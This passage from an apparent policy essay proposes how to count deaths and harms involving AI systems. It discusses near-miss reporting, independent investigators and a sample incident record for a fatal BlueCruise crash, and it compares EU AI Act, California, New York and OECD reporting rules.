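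Even a well-drafted reporting duty shouldn't make the company the only source of reports. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's database. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone provided 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Wei and Heim also cite a European survey of people who had problems with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A chatbot's maker is often also its service provider, so it may well receive more reports of harm than any public office does.

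*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups such as professionals, and reports from the public and journalists. Dixon and Frase, who wrote the paper, found that each type has gaps when used alone. For example, voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

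People who want to report a harm shouldn't have to work out which agency is responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railroad accidents and passes them to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

A single reporting office would have to record the source and date of each report before merging it with others, and note whether one source had heard about the case from another. Otherwise researchers could not use the overlap between, say, carmakers' and police reports to estimate how many crashes both had missed.

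### Near misses and independent investigators

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If a car's automation doesn't respond to a stopped car ahead and the driver looks up just in time to brake, nobody is hurt and no company has to report it. Such events are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A fault could therefore show up in near misses long before it kills enough people to affect a death rate.

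The best-known system for collecting them is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The US railroad regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined.

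Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. General-purpose AI also has users as different as hospitals, banks and teenagers. A system for one profession, such as radiologists or safety drivers, seems more likely to work than one for all AI users.

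Near misses should be excluded from any count of harms. The number of voluntary near-miss reports depends heavily on how willing people are to send them, so if they were counted, a successful campaign to encourage reporting would look like a sudden decline in safety.

Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The NTSB is the obvious model. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because it has no power to regulate. Taking part also gives companies access to information about the accident. Ford's help was essential in the BlueCruise investigations.

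An agency that investigated only famous cases would learn a lot about causes but very little about how many cases go unrecorded. If it spent part of its budget on a random sample of deaths, it could also carry out the audit in criterion 9. Most of that sample should come from deaths marked "no" or "unknown", because that is where missed cases would be. A smaller sample of deaths marked "yes" would reveal false entries.

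### Revisions, duplicates and public access

A record-keeper should expect the first report to be incomplete. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for this. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the Code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Deaths may need a much longer period, since relatives can take months to open the dead person's laptop. The record should keep old entries with their dates, so that nobody mistakes cases found in a new search of old files for a rise in deaths.

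The first agency to learn of a case could give it a random number, which would then go on the police report, the death certificate and the company's report. Researchers could use the number to match files and remove duplicates without using names. But the number would also help a stranger combine several public files and identify the dead person, so the public versions might need a different number from the internal ones.

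To publish exposure figures, a carmaker would have to report each month how many miles its customers drove with automation on, by software version. A chatbot company would have to estimate how many conversations about suicide its chatbot had and explain how it detected them. An outside auditor should check each company's method, because a larger figure would make the company look safer.

It's reasonable to hide names, home addresses and the text of private conversations. The public should still see which system and version was involved, whether it was on, and a short description of what happened. An agency employee should write that description from scratch, because redaction can leave identifiers in the text, as it did in Rafe and Das's crash narratives. A company that wants to hide more could be required to give a reason, and the secrecy would end after two years unless the agency renewed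 it.

### A record of the San Antonio crash

The table below applies the criteria to the crash in which a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda and killed its driver. No agency kept a record like this one. The facts come from the NTSB's investigation, but the entries on contribution and cause are illustrative judgements, not the board's findings.

| Field | Night of the crash, February 24, 2024 | After the NTSB's 2026 report |
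|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Police issue a number | Same number on every file |
| Harm | One death, the Honda's driver | Same |
| System and version | BlueCruise, version unknown | BlueCruise in hands-free mode, version to come from Ford |
| Human control | Driver had to watch the road | Same, but he looked at it for no more than one of the last five seconds |
| AI involvement | Yes, probable, from the driver's statement | Yes, confirmed with Ford's help |
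| AI contribution | Not assessed | Yes, probable: the car did not brake, and its monitoring classed the driver as attentive |
| Would the victim have lived if BlueCruise had been off? | Not assessed | Unknown: the driver might have paid more attention |
| Would the victim have lived if BlueCruise had behaved properly? | Not assessed | Yes, probable, if that includes detecting the driver's distraction |
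| Other factors | Honda stopped in a traffic lane | Honda's driver was drunk; reason for the stop unknown |
| Evidence | Driver's statement; request to Ford to keep its data | Data sent until six seconds before impact; nothing about the crash from the main module |
| Reporters | Driver and police | Driver, police, Ford (March 9, 2024) and NTSB |
| Exposure | Unknown | Unknown, because Ford need not publish BlueCruise mileage |
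| Audit | Not yet sampled | Not yet sampled |
| Hidden from the public | Names and addresses | Names and addresses |

The police entry alone would have put the crash on record two weeks before Ford's report, without any special equipment.

Whether the system behaved properly is the hardest question to answer. If "properly" means "as designed", not braking for the Honda was proper behaviour, because Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at that speed. If it means keeping the driver's attention on the road when the car can't detect stopped vehicles ahead, the system failed and the death is probably attributable to it. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and still answer differently unless the form's instructions define "properly". The second meaning seems better, because under the first a company could keep any harm out of the count by designing the system to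 behave in the way that caused it.

Ezell and colleagues' analysis concerns agents built on language models, but it fits this crash quite well. Ford's decision about stationary vehicles was a system factor, and the Honda stopped in the lane at night was a contextual factor. An engineer would need to know whether the failure to respond to the Honda was an error of observation or a result of Ford's design.

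### What current laws require

One of the two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, Article 55, applies to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It has been in force since August 2, 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it must look for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other companies a way to report incidents to them. Their own reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

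This comes closer to criterion 4 than NHTSA's order does, because the companies have to look. But for serious harm to someone's health, the 15-day deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A company that looked carelessly could remain unaware, and the deadline would not start.

Article 73, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread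 infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 73* places the duty in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it took effect on August 2, 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until they apply, Article 73 arguably covers nothing. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats the duty as starting with the postponed rules. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

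Many systems will fall outside Article 73 even after it takes effect. Cars are on a list of products to which it doesn't apply directly, so it would not have covered a BlueCruise crash in Munich. The amendment moved machinery to the same list, but the European Union told the Commission to add matching requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Ordinary companion chatbots aren't among the listed high-risk uses.

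California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. The OECD's 2025 Common Reporting Framework is a voluntary format with 29 criteria for describing an incident.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Makers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 to 15 days, then updates | Authorities need not publish reports |
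| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents with a likely causal link to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 in some other cases | Authorities need not publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
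| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Yearly report by a state office |
| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts it | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | None | Depends on who adopts it |

Under the European Commission's draft guide to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that this threshold will be hard to apply uniformly. One company may treat a user's severe depression as serious harm to health, while another may not do so until the user attempts suicide.

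The next table compares these rules, and NHTSA's order, with the ten criteria.

| Rule | Criteria it partly meets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the Code | Duty to look for incidents, several sources, preserved records, later revision | Covers few models, and the public sees little |
| Article 73 | Later revision, and preserved logs once the postponed rules apply | Leaves out cases with AI involvement but no likely causal link |
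| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Several reporters, in California | Leave out ordinary deaths of single users |
| OECD framework | A common format, which makes cases easier to match | Nobody has to use it |
| NHTSA's order | Involvement recorded without proof of cause, some public data | Depends on notice, lacks mileage and allows heavy redaction |

None of them requires officials to ask about AI in every relevant death, makes companies publish exposure data, or provides for random audits to find missed cases. These three gaps matter most for measuring an undercount, because a better report from a company that already knows about a harm doesn't reveal harms that nobody has noticed.

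The rules also treat the two hypothetical deaths from the beginning differently. In the United States, the taxi company would have to report the pedestrian's death, but no federal rule would make the chatbot company report the woman's suicide. California's law wouldn't cover her death either, because a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, to count as a catastrophe, so even a thousand separate suicides wouldn't qualify. In Europe, Article 55 might require a report of her death, but only if the chatbot used a model with systemic risk and the model's maker learned of its part.

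A recent European Union amendment to the Act could help with logs. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to order certain companies to retain data and give it access to their systems. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. But the Office can use the information only to enforce the Act, so it could not simply pass conversations to researchers who want to count deaths.

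### The cost of asking

Adding a question to a form takes little time. If it took a minute for each of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year, certifiers would spend 50,000 hours on it, a year's work for about 25 people. Limiting it to relevant deaths would save most of that time. Finding the answer takes much longer. If an investigator needed five hours to unlock and read each phone, the 49,000 suicides alone would take 245,000 hours a year, or more than 120 full-time investigators. Many coroners' offices already lack staff and would either fall behind on other work or tick "no" without looking. It makes more sense to ask the question everywhere, accept many "unknown" answers, and fund thorough reviews of a random sample.

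Loss of privacy can harm the living as well as the dead. Someone who expects the police to read their conversations after a suicide may stop confiding in a chatbot. That could be good if they talk to a friend instead, but bad if they talk to nobody. Families may also learn things that the person wanted to keep from them. Reviewers could limit these harms by searching only for relevant conversations and recording their conclusions instead of the text, but other researchers would then find their work harder to check.

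Recording AI involvement can also lead people to blame AI without proof. Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their death, so a broad question about chatbot use could produce thousands of "yes" answers, and some newspaper would report the total as deaths caused by AI. Narrow questions and separate fields for involvement and cause should help, but they can't stop people from quoting the wrong field. The statistics office could publish involvement counts only alongside exposure figures and the number of cases that reviewers had assessed for cause.

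The most serious drawback may be that people report less when reports lead to punishment. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write less down, which would defeat criterion 3. But mandatory reports to a law enforcer can prevent harm. When states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

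A reasonable compromise would be to punish companies for failing to report, but prevent anyone from using the report as proof of fault. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm group act legal, a serious-incident report in Europe does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. That gives companies some protection, but less than keeping the report out of court would. Full protection would also disadvantage families who sue, because they often have no other source of information. The protection should therefore cover the company's written account but not the logs behind it. Otherwise a company could put its most damaging evidence into a protected report and keep it from a jury.
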